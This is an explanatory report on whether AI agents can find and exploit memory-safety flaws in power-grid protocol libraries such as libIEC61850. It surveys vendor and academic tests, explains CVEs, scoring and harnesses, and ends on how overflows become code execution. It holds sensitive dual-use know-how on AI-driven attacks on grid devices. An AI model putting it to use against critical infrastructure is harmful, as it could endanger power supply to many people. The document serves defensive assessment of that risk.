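# AI agents and the exploitation of memory-safety flaws in power-grid protocol software

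## Grid protocols, the libraries that implement them, and memory-safety flaws

Power-grid protocol software is the code that control centres, substations and field devices use to exchange measurements and commands. It belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of it is written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer. Mistakes can create memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such a flaw can let the sender of a malformed message crash a device or, in worse cases, run their own code on it. Human researchers have reported such flaws in grid software since at least 2015. AI agents, language models that work towards a goal over many steps, can now look for them too. How well do they find these flaws, can they exploit them, and how much danger does that add for the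 grid?

AI agents are good at finding these flaws. In a recent test, they still needed expert help to exploit one on a real programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs a physical process. There is least evidence on whether they can get from a compromised device to a blackout. Forescout, an industrial security company, built a tool around Claude models and used it to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the software components that connect devices to a network. It confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026). Forescout also used AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC to another. This took about eight and a half hours, and ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes researchers steering the model away from dead ends.

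Newer models need less human guidance, at least on office networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models each took over Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network, in every completed run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, had disabled the models' safeguards and included no human defenders. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research firm, not a utility. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test closer to grid conditions, in an isolated laboratory at the contractor Booz Allen. Models there met every objective across eight scenarios and moved physical equipment, though Booz Allen both ran and judged the test.

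GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. Memory-safety flaws may not matter much to an attacker who has already reached a grid network, because the way the protocols work means some grid equipment carries out commands from anyone who can send them.

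### From the control centre to the breaker

Suppose an operator wants to open a circuit breaker, the switch that interrupts the current on a line, at a distant substation. The operator enters the command in a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which also gathers readings from the network. Once the operator confirms, the SCADA server creates a message containing the station's address, the breaker's number and the state the breaker should take. The message follows DNP3 or IEC 60870-5-104, two protocols that do much the same job, and the choice between them depends largely on the region.

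A gateway at the substation unpacks the message. In a digital substation, the gateway then translates the command into IEC 61850, the standard for communication between substation devices, and sends it to an intelligent electronic device (IED), which measures, protects or switches power equipment. The IED checks that the operation is allowed, energises the coil that trips the breaker, and reports the breaker's new position back along the same route. In a power plant, a controller often takes the place of the IED.

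IEC 61850 includes three protocols. The gateway's request travels as MMS (Manufacturing Message Specification). According to Claroty's *MMS Under the Microscope*, an MMS device presents a set of virtual objects, such as a breaker position or a protection setting, and the manufacturer ties each object to the real element inside the device. Writing a new value to the breaker-position object therefore moves the breaker. GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) is used when a request and a reply would take too long. An IED that detects a fault broadcasts the event, and other IEDs react at once. The third protocol, Sampled Values, carries a continuous stream of digitised current and voltage readings, which an IED uses to detect faults.

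| Protocol | What it carries | Where utilities use it |
|---|---|---|
| DNP3 | Readings and commands between control centre and substation | Mainly North America, in electricity and water |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | Readings and commands between control centre and substation | Mainly Europe and parts of Asia |
| MMS | Requests, settings and reports between SCADA or a gateway and an IED | Digital substations |
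| GOOSE | Fast event broadcasts between IEDs | Digital substations |
| Sampled values | Streams of measurements from sensors to IEDs | Digital substations |

Engineers designed these protocols for closed networks, often private lines with known equipment at both ends, and the original versions gave a receiving device no way to verify who had sent a command. Standards bodies later added authentication as extensions, which protect a link only if both ends support them. Claroty, an industrial security vendor, accidentally halted an ABB controller with a test message. The message happened to be a valid but undocumented system command, which the controller executed without authentication, and no memory error was involved. ABB told Claroty that this behaviour was intended and that it planned to add authentication. The case shows that an attacker can sometimes stop a device by using its intended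 functions, though one controller is not enough to establish how common the problem is.

### A few libraries in many products

A vendor that wants its relay to support MMS can write the code itself or use a protocol library, which is reusable code for reading and writing a standard's messages. Writing the code from scratch is unattractive. MMS dates from the 1990s and comes from a family of network standards that TCP/IP displaced. Engineers later moved it to TCP/IP by wrapping the old layers inside the new ones, so most MMS servers that Claroty observed also implement the old session, presentation and association layers. The text of the standard is not open to the public, which Claroty blames for the scarcity of online documentation. A vendor's product must also work with everyone else's, and a widely used library makes that much easier.

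A few suppliers serve the market. The German company MZ Automation publishes two open source libraries, libIEC61850 for MMS and GOOSE and lib60870 for IEC 60870-5-104. Triangle MicroWorks sells a commercial IEC 61850 library, and SISCO sells an MMS product that Siemens has used. Researchers also use this code. For *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) built a simulated substation device around libIEC61850 to test AI agents.

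A library becomes part of the firmware of every product that includes it, so a single error in it appears in products from many vendors. To fix the error, the maintainer must correct the library, each vendor must issue firmware containing the new version, and each utility must install that firmware, which often happens slowly. Forescout's study shows how widely flaws spread in related software. Siemens found affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON lines, and Help Net Security notes that some other products no longer have a vendor to repair them.

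Official advisories show only roughly where the grid libraries are used. On 23 July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued advisories for libIEC61850 and lib60870. WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) lists energy as the sector that uses libIEC61850 and water among the users of lib60870. A week later CISA described further lib60870 flaws, which affected the energy, water, critical manufacturing and chemical sectors, according to *Daily OT Security News* (2026), a summary from the device-security vendor Viakoo. Knowing the sector does not tell an operator which products contain the library. An earlier advisory, CISA's *MZ Automation libIEC61850*, lists the affected versions of the library, but an operator who owns a relay still has to find out from its manufacturer whether it contains one of them.

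Products that share a library can differ in how exposed they are, because vendors compile it for different processors, switch off services they do not need and add their own protections. A message that crashes one product has a fair chance of crashing another, but an exploit that runs the attacker's instructions usually needs reworking because it depends on the device's memory layout.

### How a message corrupts memory

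Take an invented protocol in which every message starts with a number, the length, followed by a device name of that many characters. A careless program handles the message like this:

```
read length from the message
reserve 16 bytes for the name
copy length bytes from the message into the name
```

If the length is 5 and the name has five letters, the copy works correctly. If the length is 40, the copy continues past the sixteenth byte and overwrites whatever the program stores next to the name. The program doesn't check whether the length exceeds the reserved space, so it can write past that space. It also doesn't check whether the length exceeds the number of bytes that arrived, so it can read past the end of the received data.

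Code that parses real grid messages has many more places where this mistake can occur. MMS encodes each element as a tag, a length and a value, and the value can contain further elements encoded the same way. The code has to check every stated length against the space reserved for the value, the enclosing element and the whole message. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66364* describes a missing check in libIEC61850 that allowed an inner element's stated length to exceed that of the element enclosing it.

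What follows from such an error depends largely on where the memory lies.

A stack overflow writes past the end of a buffer on the stack, the area where a running function keeps its local variables. The stack also holds the address where the program should continue when the function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can redirect the program, so stack overflows have been a classic way to get code execution, the ability to run instructions of the attacker's choice.

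A heap overflow does the same on the heap, the memory from which a program requests blocks as it needs them. The neighbouring memory may hold unrelated data or the heap's own bookkeeping, so the attacker usually has to influence what lies next to the buffer to exploit the overflow. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49035* (2026) describes a heap overflow in libIEC61850 that allowed code execution only when the random placement of memory, a standard protection, was switched off.

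In an out-of-bounds read, a program reads beyond the data it received without changing anything in memory. It may send the extra data back to the attacker, which can expose secrets or the layout of memory, or it may crash when it tries to read an address it has no permission to read. For the mismatched lengths in libIEC61850, Lutra Security lists a crash of the receiving process but no data leak.

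A null-pointer crash has a simpler cause. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer, whose value is zero, points to nothing. If a message omits a part that the program expects, and the program follows the resulting null pointer, the operating system normally stops the program. This usually causes denial of service, meaning that a device or program stops working or responding, and an attacker rarely gets more.

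### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

When someone reports a flaw and an authorised body catalogues it, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number. Its record describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49035* (2026), for the heap overflow mentioned above, also credits Abhinav Agarwal with reporting it and includes a short assessment by CISA, which recorded no exploitation and a "total" technical impact. A CVE number is evidence that a flaw exists, but at best weak evidence that anyone can exploit it.

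Records also assign each flaw a class from a common catalogue of weaknesses, and the classes overlap. In NIST's *CVE-2022-2972* (2022), the US standards institute classifies a libIEC61850 flaw as an "out-of-bounds write", while the government's industrial response team classifies it as a "stack-based buffer overflow". Both are right, since a stack-based buffer overflow is a type of out-of-bounds write, but a count of flaws by class will depend on which label is used.

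The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. For example, CVE-2022-2970 is a stack overflow in libIEC61850 that an attacker can reach over a network, without unusual conditions, an account or a user's help. CVSS version 3.1 gives each of these four judgements a fixed weight, and the score for ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. The flaw can cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each weighted 0.56, so the impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.9. The unrounded sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. This matches the US National Vulnerability Database score reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2022-2970*.

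The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Major Security Vulnerabilities in Industrial MMS Protocol Libraries* (2024) gives the same flaw a score of 10.0. Version 3.1 yields 10.0 only if the scorer decides that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, so the two scores reflect a disagreement about reach rather than about the bug itself. For a flaw that only stops the program, that decision moves the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The class of a flaw does not determine its score either. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50039* (2026) gives a score of 8.7 under the newer version 4.0 to a stack overflow that affects only availability, while the heap overflow from the same month has a score of 9.2. Base scores also do not account for how many substations contain the library.

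### Claroty's five flaws

Claroty's study of MMS is the best historical example of how protocols, libraries and memory-safety flaws are connected, and humans did it with conventional tools. Claroty fuzzed two popular libraries, the open-source libIEC61850 and a commercial one from Triangle MicroWorks, using a program called AFL to generate huge numbers of altered messages and record which ones caused a crash. It started with libIEC61850 because it could compile that library's code for fuzzing. It had only the finished binary of the commercial library, so AFL had to run it in an emulator, which was slower. The fuzzers ran for several days, until they stopped reaching new parts of the code.

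A crash in one function does not necessarily bring down a device, so Claroty replayed each crashing message against the complete demonstration server that came with each library and kept the distinct cases that stopped it. Five flaws remained. The suppliers patched them in September and October 2022, two years before the technical details appeared. The Hacker News lists them with these classes and scores:

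| CVE number | Library | Class | Consequence | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-2970 | libIEC61850 | Stack overflow | Crash or code execution | 10.0 |
| CVE-2022-2971 | libIEC61850 | Type confusion (data treated as the wrong kind) | Crash | 8.6 |
| CVE-2022-2972 | libIEC61850 | Stack overflow | Crash or code execution | 10.0 |
| CVE-2022-2973 | libIEC61850 | Null pointer | Crash | 8.6 |
| CVE-2022-38138 | Triangle MicroWorks | Uninitialised pointer (address never set) | Denial of service | 7.5 |

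Claroty describes CVE-2022-2972 in the most detail, and the flaw is almost identical to the one in the toy parser. The library copied a text field into a fixed-size space on the stack without checking the field's length, and the sender controlled both the size and the content of the overflow. Claroty demonstrated code execution against the library and judged it easy wherever the manufacturer had left out hardening, the compiler and operating-system protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Claroty says embedded devices often lack these protections. CISA, a government agency rather than a security vendor, agrees about the possible consequences.

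The researchers then sent the messages they had collected to every controller in their laboratory that supported MMS. One message, generated while testing a different company's library, crashed a Siemens SIPROTEC 5, a current and widely used IED. Siemens traced the crash to a flaw in SISCO's library that already had a CVE number from 2015, CVE-2015-6574. The device had shipped with an outdated copy of the library, and the updated firmware dates from December 2022.

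On the physical devices, though, Claroty reports crashes and a halt but no code execution. Kanmani (2025) later had similar results in *IEDFuRL*, a thesis at the Indian Institute of Science. Kanmani fuzzed a Siemens and a Hitachi Energy device from the outside, because vendors encrypt firmware updates and seldom release the source code. Of the twelve bugs reported, ten caused denial of service, one disclosed information and one let a value exceed its permitted bounds.

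### Agents and harnesses

A fuzzer mutates inputs without understanding the code, whereas an AI agent can read the code, guess that a check is missing, write a test and revise the guess if the test fails. The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents* distinguishes chatbots, which answer prompts, from agents, which choose their own sequence of actions and operate other software in pursuit of a goal. In CritBench, the model picks a tool, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model adds that output to its memory before picking again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or text.

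The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and checks, and it has a large effect on results. Keppler and colleagues ran five models on substation tasks with and without tools made for the grid protocols. Success rose from 58.1 per cent, when the models mostly had to type their own shell commands, to 77.8 per cent with the tools. The tasks covered configuration files, recorded traffic and valid commands to a live server, so they measured familiarity with the protocols, not skill with memory-safety flaws. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on a test by Frenos, a security company, in which ten models planned attacks on industrial systems. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said that the setup was fairly simple and that a better harness could have raised the scores. A failure in such tests may therefore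 be due to the model or the harness.

### Six premises

The claim that agents endanger the grid through memory-safety flaws depends on six premises, and good evidence for one provides little support for the others. An agent might find hundreds of flaws that cause only crashes, or write an exploit that works perfectly on a device whose loss would barely affect the grid.

1. Agents find memory-safety flaws in grid protocol software, including ones that people and older tools have missed.
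2. They turn those flaws into working exploits, inputs or programs that reliably produce an effect the attacker wants beyond a crash, even against software with hardening.
3. The skill carries over from ordinary computers to field devices, with their closed firmware and unusual processors.
4. A compromised device leads to a physical effect on the grid, despite backup protection and human operators.
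5. The exploits give attackers something they lack, when stolen passwords and unauthenticated commands may already serve their purpose.
6. Repairs reach the devices too late to prevent the attack.

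## Finding flaws in protocol code

AI agents find memory-safety flaws in network code, including some that people and fuzzers had missed for years. Most of the evidence comes from software that resembles grid protocol libraries, such as the TCP/IP stacks that Forescout searched. There is less evidence from grid code itself. The AFL-ICP project found seven new flaws in programs that implement IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104), but a conventional fuzzer ran the search, and language models only prepared it and checked the results. Neither project examined libIEC61850 or lib60870.

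Both libraries got new CVE numbers in 2026, but these can't count as AI results. The record for the heap overflow in libIEC61850 names the person who reported it, which doesn't show whether the finder used a model, a fuzzer or neither.

### From a suspicion to a reachable flaw

An agent reading the invented parser, which reserves 16 bytes for a device name, can flag the unchecked copy within seconds. The agent may be wrong, because another function may reject long names before the parser runs. To confirm the flaw, the agent has to run the program with a long name and observe the memory error. An attacker may still be unable to reach a confirmed flaw, because the vendor may have switched the service off or the program may accept such messages only from a logged-in administrator.

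*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspected flaw that failed this kind of check. The researchers' agent was examining firmware, the software inside a device, when it found blank encryption keys in the code and reported a flaw in the device's Bluetooth encryption. The researchers pressed it to validate the claim. Captured Bluetooth traffic showed that the device's configuration never activated that part of the code, and the agent withdrew the finding.

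A successful test can also produce a false positive. Agents in the same project reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept they had run against their own copy of the application. A second round of agents cut the list in half, but the researchers still found many false positives when they checked the rest by hand. Some flaws existed only in the test set-up, and one depended on credentials that only the company's developers had.

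### Fuzzers and memory-error detectors

A fuzzer such as AFL, which Claroty used on the MMS libraries, starts with a few valid messages, called seeds, and alters them. It records which parts of the code each message reaches. It then makes further changes to the messages that reached new code, so over hours or days it tests code deeper in the program.

The fuzzer also has to detect when an input causes an error. It can watch for crashes, but many memory errors don't cause one. If the parser writes 17 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, the extra byte may land in memory that nothing else uses, and the program keeps running. To catch such errors, a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer puts forbidden memory around each buffer, checks every access while the program runs, and stops the program at the first invalid one. Developers turn the detector on when they compile the program, so they normally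 need the source code.

Such a detector is a ready-made oracle, an automatic check of whether a claimed flaw is real. This makes memory-safety flaws unusually well suited to automated search. No general tool can do the same for logic errors, such as a server accepting a command it should have refused.

Fuzzers have trouble reaching code that runs only after the client and server have exchanged certain messages. An IEC 104 client, for example, has to activate data transfer before it exchanges ordinary readings and commands with the server, and a fuzzer that changes bytes at random can waste hours failing at this first step. Fuzzers also stop spending time on code that yields nothing new. In addition, someone has to write a test driver, a small program that feeds messages to the code being tested.

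Models can help with all of this because they can read the code and its documentation. Bajaj and colleagues used a model to look for flaws in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, and it found a size check that was the wrong way round, directly below a comment describing the correct behaviour. The error caused a heap overflow and had shipped with macOS since September 2023. Anyone reading the line with the right question in mind could easily see it, but a fuzzer would have needed a test driver that varied several buffer sizes and the incoming network data at the same time.

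Models can also steer a fuzzer. In the Linux kernel, which Google has fuzzed continuously since 2016, Bajaj and colleagues found around 200 distinct crashes with AI assistance, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers so far. One bug had remained in the kernel for over four years because it appeared only when two unrelated pieces of code ran at almost the same moment. The agent worked out which functions were connected and pointed the fuzzer at them.

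### Forescout's search of ten TCP/IP stacks

TCP/IP stacks are a good stand-in for grid protocol libraries because they parse untrusted messages, many are written in C, and vendors build the same few stacks into many products. A substation device that supports MMS over a modern network also contains a TCP/IP stack, so a flaw in that stack can expose the device even though the stack doesn't handle grid commands.

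Forescout sells industrial security products, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives the title of its report as *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*. As Help Net Security describes the method, researchers first drew on records of their earlier investigations to write 32 scanning rules for mistakes such as copying more data than a buffer can hold. Conventional code scanners used the rules to flag suspect code, and agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. Researchers could step in and guide the work.

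The system produced 362 findings, and 312 remained after Forescout removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, of which 66 were new. Forescout rated 52 per cent of the new flaws as high or critical in severity. It reported 54 of the new flaws to the developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions. The remaining 12 may still matter, since devices often contain old versions of the software.

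The system's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, was 99 out of 312, or about 32 per cent. Nobody knows how many flaws the ten stacks contain, so Forescout used 82 known ones to estimate recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds. The system rediscovered 33 of them, or about 40 per cent. This figure may be too high because the scanning rules came from past investigations, possibly the same ones that had uncovered some of the 82 flaws, and the models' training data may have included public advisories about them.

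A search that misses 60 per cent of the known flaws can't show that a library is safe. Low recall matters much less to an attacker, who may need only one flaw. Help Net Security reports that the system did best on memory errors in code that processes network traffic, the kind of flaw at issue in grid libraries. It did worse on logic or design faults, such as predictable values that should have been random.

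Forescout spent $935 on models for automated code inspection. The report's figure of $2.58 per finding, which Infosecurity Magazine repeats, divides that amount by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms. Adding the estimated cost of the tests that ran the software brings the total model cost to between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, which is 48 minutes of validation per confirmed flaw. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour for a researcher, validation adds about $81 per flaw, more than the models cost.

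Forescout compares these 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. Its *Project Memoria* page reports 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks over 18 months. The speed-up is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 90 hours exclude the time Forescout spent building the system, writing the rules and preparing the test environments. Seven of the ten stacks had also been part of the earlier research, so the team was already familiar with them. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI had compressed the work of expert researchers without removing the need for them.

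Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents and helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication code. Four were critical and allowed remote code execution, and the affected components included the Windows TCP/IP stack.

### AFL-ICP and the IEC 104 flaws

A model with no exposure to a protocol's rules tends to make them up. But industrial protocol specifications are hard to give to a model because they are long and much of their detail is in tables and diagrams. The specification for EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in factories, is 1,444 pages long. *AFL-ICP* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns such a document into instructions for a fuzzer.

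The system splits the document by chapter, converts the diagrams into text and discards anything unrelated to messages. A model then records the layout of each message, the order in which messages may occur, and the rules that link fields. It checks the result against the document and corrects the differences. A model uses this material to write the seeds, and a coding agent writes the code that lets the fuzzer separate messages and track the server's state.

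The fuzzer then runs for 24 hours with no model involved, while AddressSanitizer catches memory errors. Afterwards, a model compares the recorded requests and replies with the specification and must cite the clause that the program violated. Meng and colleagues replayed each of these findings to remove any that the model had made up.

They tested seven programs and found 24 new flaws:

| Protocol | Programs tested | Memory errors | Logic and specification errors |
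|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 104 | FreyrSCADA, IEC104 | 4 | 3 |
| EtherNet/IP | OpENer, EIPScanner | 3 | 5 |
| SLMP (factory equipment) | libslmp2 | 1 | 4 |
| Modbus TCP | libmodbus, libplctag | 0 | 4 |

Only IEC 104 was designed for the link between control centre and substation, so the first row is the direct evidence on grid protocol code. The division into columns depends on how one labels the flaws. Of the four memory errors in IEC 104 code, two are null-pointer crashes, one is a memory leak, in which the program fails to release memory it has used, and one is a denial of service from mishandled data. The column of logic errors includes a missing length check that leads to an out-of-bounds memory access. If a memory-safety flaw is one that makes a program access memory it should not, IEC 104 has three. Meng and colleagues report no code execution from any of them.

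It is also unclear how much of this depended on AI. Meng and colleagues ran AFLNet, the conventional fuzzer they built AFL-ICP on, against the same programs. AFLNet found all three memory errors in the EtherNet/IP code, but missed two of the three in the open source IEC 104 program and the one in the SLMP library. AFLNet also had some help from AI in this comparison, because it used the protocol code that the AI agent had written.

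The seeds made the biggest difference in FreyrSCADA, a closed-source IEC 104 product. AFL-ICP reached about 15 protocol states there on average, compared with 5 for AFLNet, because its seeds contained a valid opening exchange. When a model wrote seeds for SLMP from general knowledge instead of the specification, many were invalid, and the fuzzer covered less code than it had without any AI.

None of the fuzzers crashed libmodbus, which other researchers had already fuzzed heavily. Well-tested libraries probably yield fewer new memory errors, so the IEC 104 results are a poor guide to what AFL-ICP would find in libIEC61850. However, most of the preparation used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably read a specification more accurately.

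### Firmware without source code

An attacker who wants to find a flaw in a relay usually has compiled firmware at best. A compiler throws away most names and often the sizes and types of the data. A decompiler turns the machine code back into something like C, but it has to guess the missing parts. The source code of the imaginary parser would show that the name has 16 bytes. The reconstructed code may show only a write to some position in memory, which could be an overflow or a legitimate write into a larger structure. Wrong guesses create false alarms, and each one takes more model calls to investigate. In Forescout's study, inspecting compiled software cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took roughly twice as long.

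Bajaj and colleagues had the same problem with Windows drivers. Their agents did poorly on machine code and much better once a decompiler had translated it. Restoring the correct data types and giving functions meaningful names also reduced false alarms. Most of the suspected flaws were still not real, and a person had to sort them.

For firmware, the agent first worked out which open source projects the firmware probably contained. It then looked for known flaws in those projects, searched their source code for new ones, and checked whether the vulnerable code was present and reachable in the device. This shortcut would suit grid equipment that contains libIEC61850, because the library's source is public even when the relay's firmware is not. Claroty's SIPROTEC 5 case, where a current device contained an outdated library with a flaw published years earlier, shows why such a search could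 succeed.

Confirming a flaw in firmware is slower than confirming one in ordinary software because someone has to buy the device or do considerable work to emulate it. The agent once asked the Arizona State University team to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and recommended specific models. Bajaj and colleagues say they found vulnerabilities in small, real-world firmware, but give no count because the vendors are still dealing with them.

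Claroty tried what it calls "hands-free" research on a Zenitel video intercom used in high-security buildings and industrial sites. Claroty's researchers had found five flaws in the device the year before, after several hours of analysis. This time, Claroty gave Claude Opus 4.6 the vendor's software update and a short prompt. The agent unpacked the firmware within a minute, detected that the web service was compressed, installed a tool to decompress it, and loaded the result into a decompiler. It delivered a report in less than ten minutes. Claroty already knew about most of the flaws in the report, although their technical details had never been public.

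The test involved more human help than its name suggests. Claroty had connected the decompiler to the agent, written detailed instructions on how to analyse such software, and told the agent to start with the web service because the company expected weaknesses there. The agent worked from decompiled code, and Claroty describes no attempt to trigger the flaws on an actual intercom. Four of the five original flaws let an attacker inject commands or scripts into the web interface and were not memory errors. Such injection flaws are often easier to recognise in decompiled code than a miscalculated length.

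The security company Finite State has analysed a wider range of devices, including industrial controllers. Over six months its team examined 35 firmware images with a system built around language models. The system flagged 802 possible command and code injection flaws that survived a first round of checks, and the team demonstrated 68 of them. Including exploited memory-corruption flaws, the total was more than 140 demonstrations. These figures come from a press release for a conference talk.

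### Sorting out false alarms

Small benchmarks make finding flaws look easier than it is. In 2025 Forescout tested 50 models on basic tasks, such as finding a buffer overflow in a short piece of code, and 55 per cent failed. In 2026 it gave the same tasks to eight newer models with access to a terminal, and all of them passed.

Forescout then gave the eight models a harder task. It chose an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks, in which its researchers had already found serious flaws by hand. It removed some of the easier flaws and asked each model, five times, to find one that allowed code execution. Only 5 of the 40 runs succeeded. In 28 runs the model reported a flaw that was not real or not exploitable, and in the other 7 it wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times. In one of those runs it found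 a flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed, though it was a command injection and not a memory error. Kimi K2.5, which had passed all the basic tests, raised a false alarm in all five runs.

Forescout got better results with a better harness called RAPTOR, a set of agents that use conventional code scanners. On the latest version of OpenNDS, RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them. Another agent tested the remaining six against a running copy of the program, which left two real and previously unknown flaws, a heap overflow and a group of memory leaks. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, had flagged both at the start, so the agents' main contribution was to rule out the other 70 alerts.

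*Refuted by Default*, from Dragos, another industrial security company, describes a system designed around this kind of rejection. Dragos used Claude Mythos Preview to search its own products for flaws. One group of agents reports every conceivable flaw, and a second group, the checkers, tries to disprove each report. The checkers see only the location of the suspected flaw and a guess at its severity. Dragos withholds the first agent's reasoning because it found that checkers tend to accept a persuasive argument. If a checker is unsure, it rejects the claim. An agent then has to reproduce each surviving flaw three times from a clean start, and a final agent challenges any exaggeration in the written report.

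In its largest search, Dragos ran about 6,900 agents over three days. They produced 2,094 candidate flaws, of which the checkers refuted about 79 per cent. Dragos then tested ten attacks, each combining several flaws, on a running system. Five worked completely and four worked in part. The agents had rated eight of the ten as critical based on the code, but only two kept that rating after the tests.

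Running the software is useful only if the test reaches the right code. In one Dragos run, 748 agents confirmed nothing because their test account lacked permission to use the function they were examining. With the account fixed, the same candidates yielded 12 confirmed findings for about a twentieth of the computing effort. Memory errors were easier to confirm because a crash that the agents could reproduce needed no debate, and Dragos says this is why its work on parsers had the best yield.

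The share of candidates that survive confirmation varies widely:

| Search | Figures from | Candidates | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten TCP/IP stacks | Help Net Security | 312 | 99 | 32% |
| Dragos products, tested live | Dragos | 313 | 86 | 27% |
| Firmware, injection flaws only | Finite State | 802 | 68 | 8% |
| OpenNDS with RAPTOR | Forescout | 72 | 2 | 3% |

These percentages aren't comparable across systems, because each team started counting at a different point. Finite State's 802 candidates had already passed one round of checks, while RAPTOR's 72 were raw alerts. Some unconfirmed candidates may also be real flaws that nobody managed to trigger.

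Cost is unlikely to limit such searches. Niels Provos, a security engineer writing for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put the cost of running the AI model at $30 to $150 per codebase. He used GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, to find a memory flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. His system confirmed the flaw by running the code with a memory-error detector.

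False alarms burden software maintainers more than attackers, because an attacker can discard a dubious finding but a maintainer who receives it as a report has to check it. Dos Santos says in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that vendors already struggle with the number of genuine reports and now have to sort through invented ones too.

### Flaws between two programs

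Some flaws arise from the way two programs interact. For example, two email servers may interpret the boundary between messages differently, and an attacker can use the difference to get past checks on the sender. A substation gateway that translates IEC 104 commands into IEC 61850 could in principle have the same kind of problem. A memory-error detector wouldn't detect it, because both programs may be handling memory correctly.

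*ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng et al., 2026) tested five models on flaws of this type. Its 80 small networks covered areas such as internet addressing, email and VPNs, but no industrial protocols. The agents could send traffic to the running systems but had no access to the source code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, achieving the required effect in 48.8 per cent of the networks when given a step-by-step description of the attack, and in 12.5 per cent when given only the goal and the addresses it could contact.

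*ProtoArena* reports no new flaws. Its attacks came from published research, so it measures whether agents can work out and execute a known kind of attack. The low score without guidance still matters for the grid because an attacker who can send messages to a relay but has no copy of its firmware faces similar conditions. Anyone looking for flaws in libIEC61850 or lib60870 has a much easier task, because they can download the source code and test it on their own computer.

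## From a crash to a working exploit

An agent that confirms a memory-safety flaw usually has a message that crashes the program. Getting the device to run an attacker's own instructions takes much more work. The strongest AI agents can now do that work for a substantial minority of known flaws in ordinary software. Standard hardening defeats most of their exploits, but newer models get past it more often. The published tests cover web browsers, operating systems and common C and C++ programs, and none has a separate score for grid protocol libraries.

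### The ladder

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, describe exploitation as a ladder and criticise earlier tests of AI agents for treating a crash as success. Their version has 16 separate achievements. A simpler one, with hardening as a rung of its own, looks like this:

| Rung | What the attacker achieves | How a test can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program stops | The input stops the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
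| Controlled memory access | Reads or writes memory of the attacker's choice | The attacker retrieves a random secret from memory |
| Hijacked program flow | The program continues at an address the attacker chose | The program jumps to a target that changes with every test |
| Code execution, hardening off | The attacker's instructions run on an unprotected build | The program does something it would never do by itself |
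| Code execution, hardening on | The same happens with the usual protections in place | The same check, on a protected build |

In the invented parser, an overlong device name will probably crash the program. To do more than crash it, the sender must work out what follows the 16-byte buffer in memory and choose the bytes that overwrite it. Replacing a pointer may make the program read or write wherever the new pointer leads, and replacing a return address makes the program continue at an address the sender chose.

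Some flaws, such as most null-pointer errors, can only cause a crash, however skilled the attacker. So when an agent gets no further than a crash, it may lack the skill to do more, or the flaw may not allow more.

### What hardening does

Stack protection guards the return address. When a function starts, the program places a secret random value, called a canary, between the local variables and the return address. Before the function returns, the program checks that the canary is unchanged. An overflow that runs from the name buffer to the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. Canaries don't protect against a heap overflow, which doesn't touch the stack.

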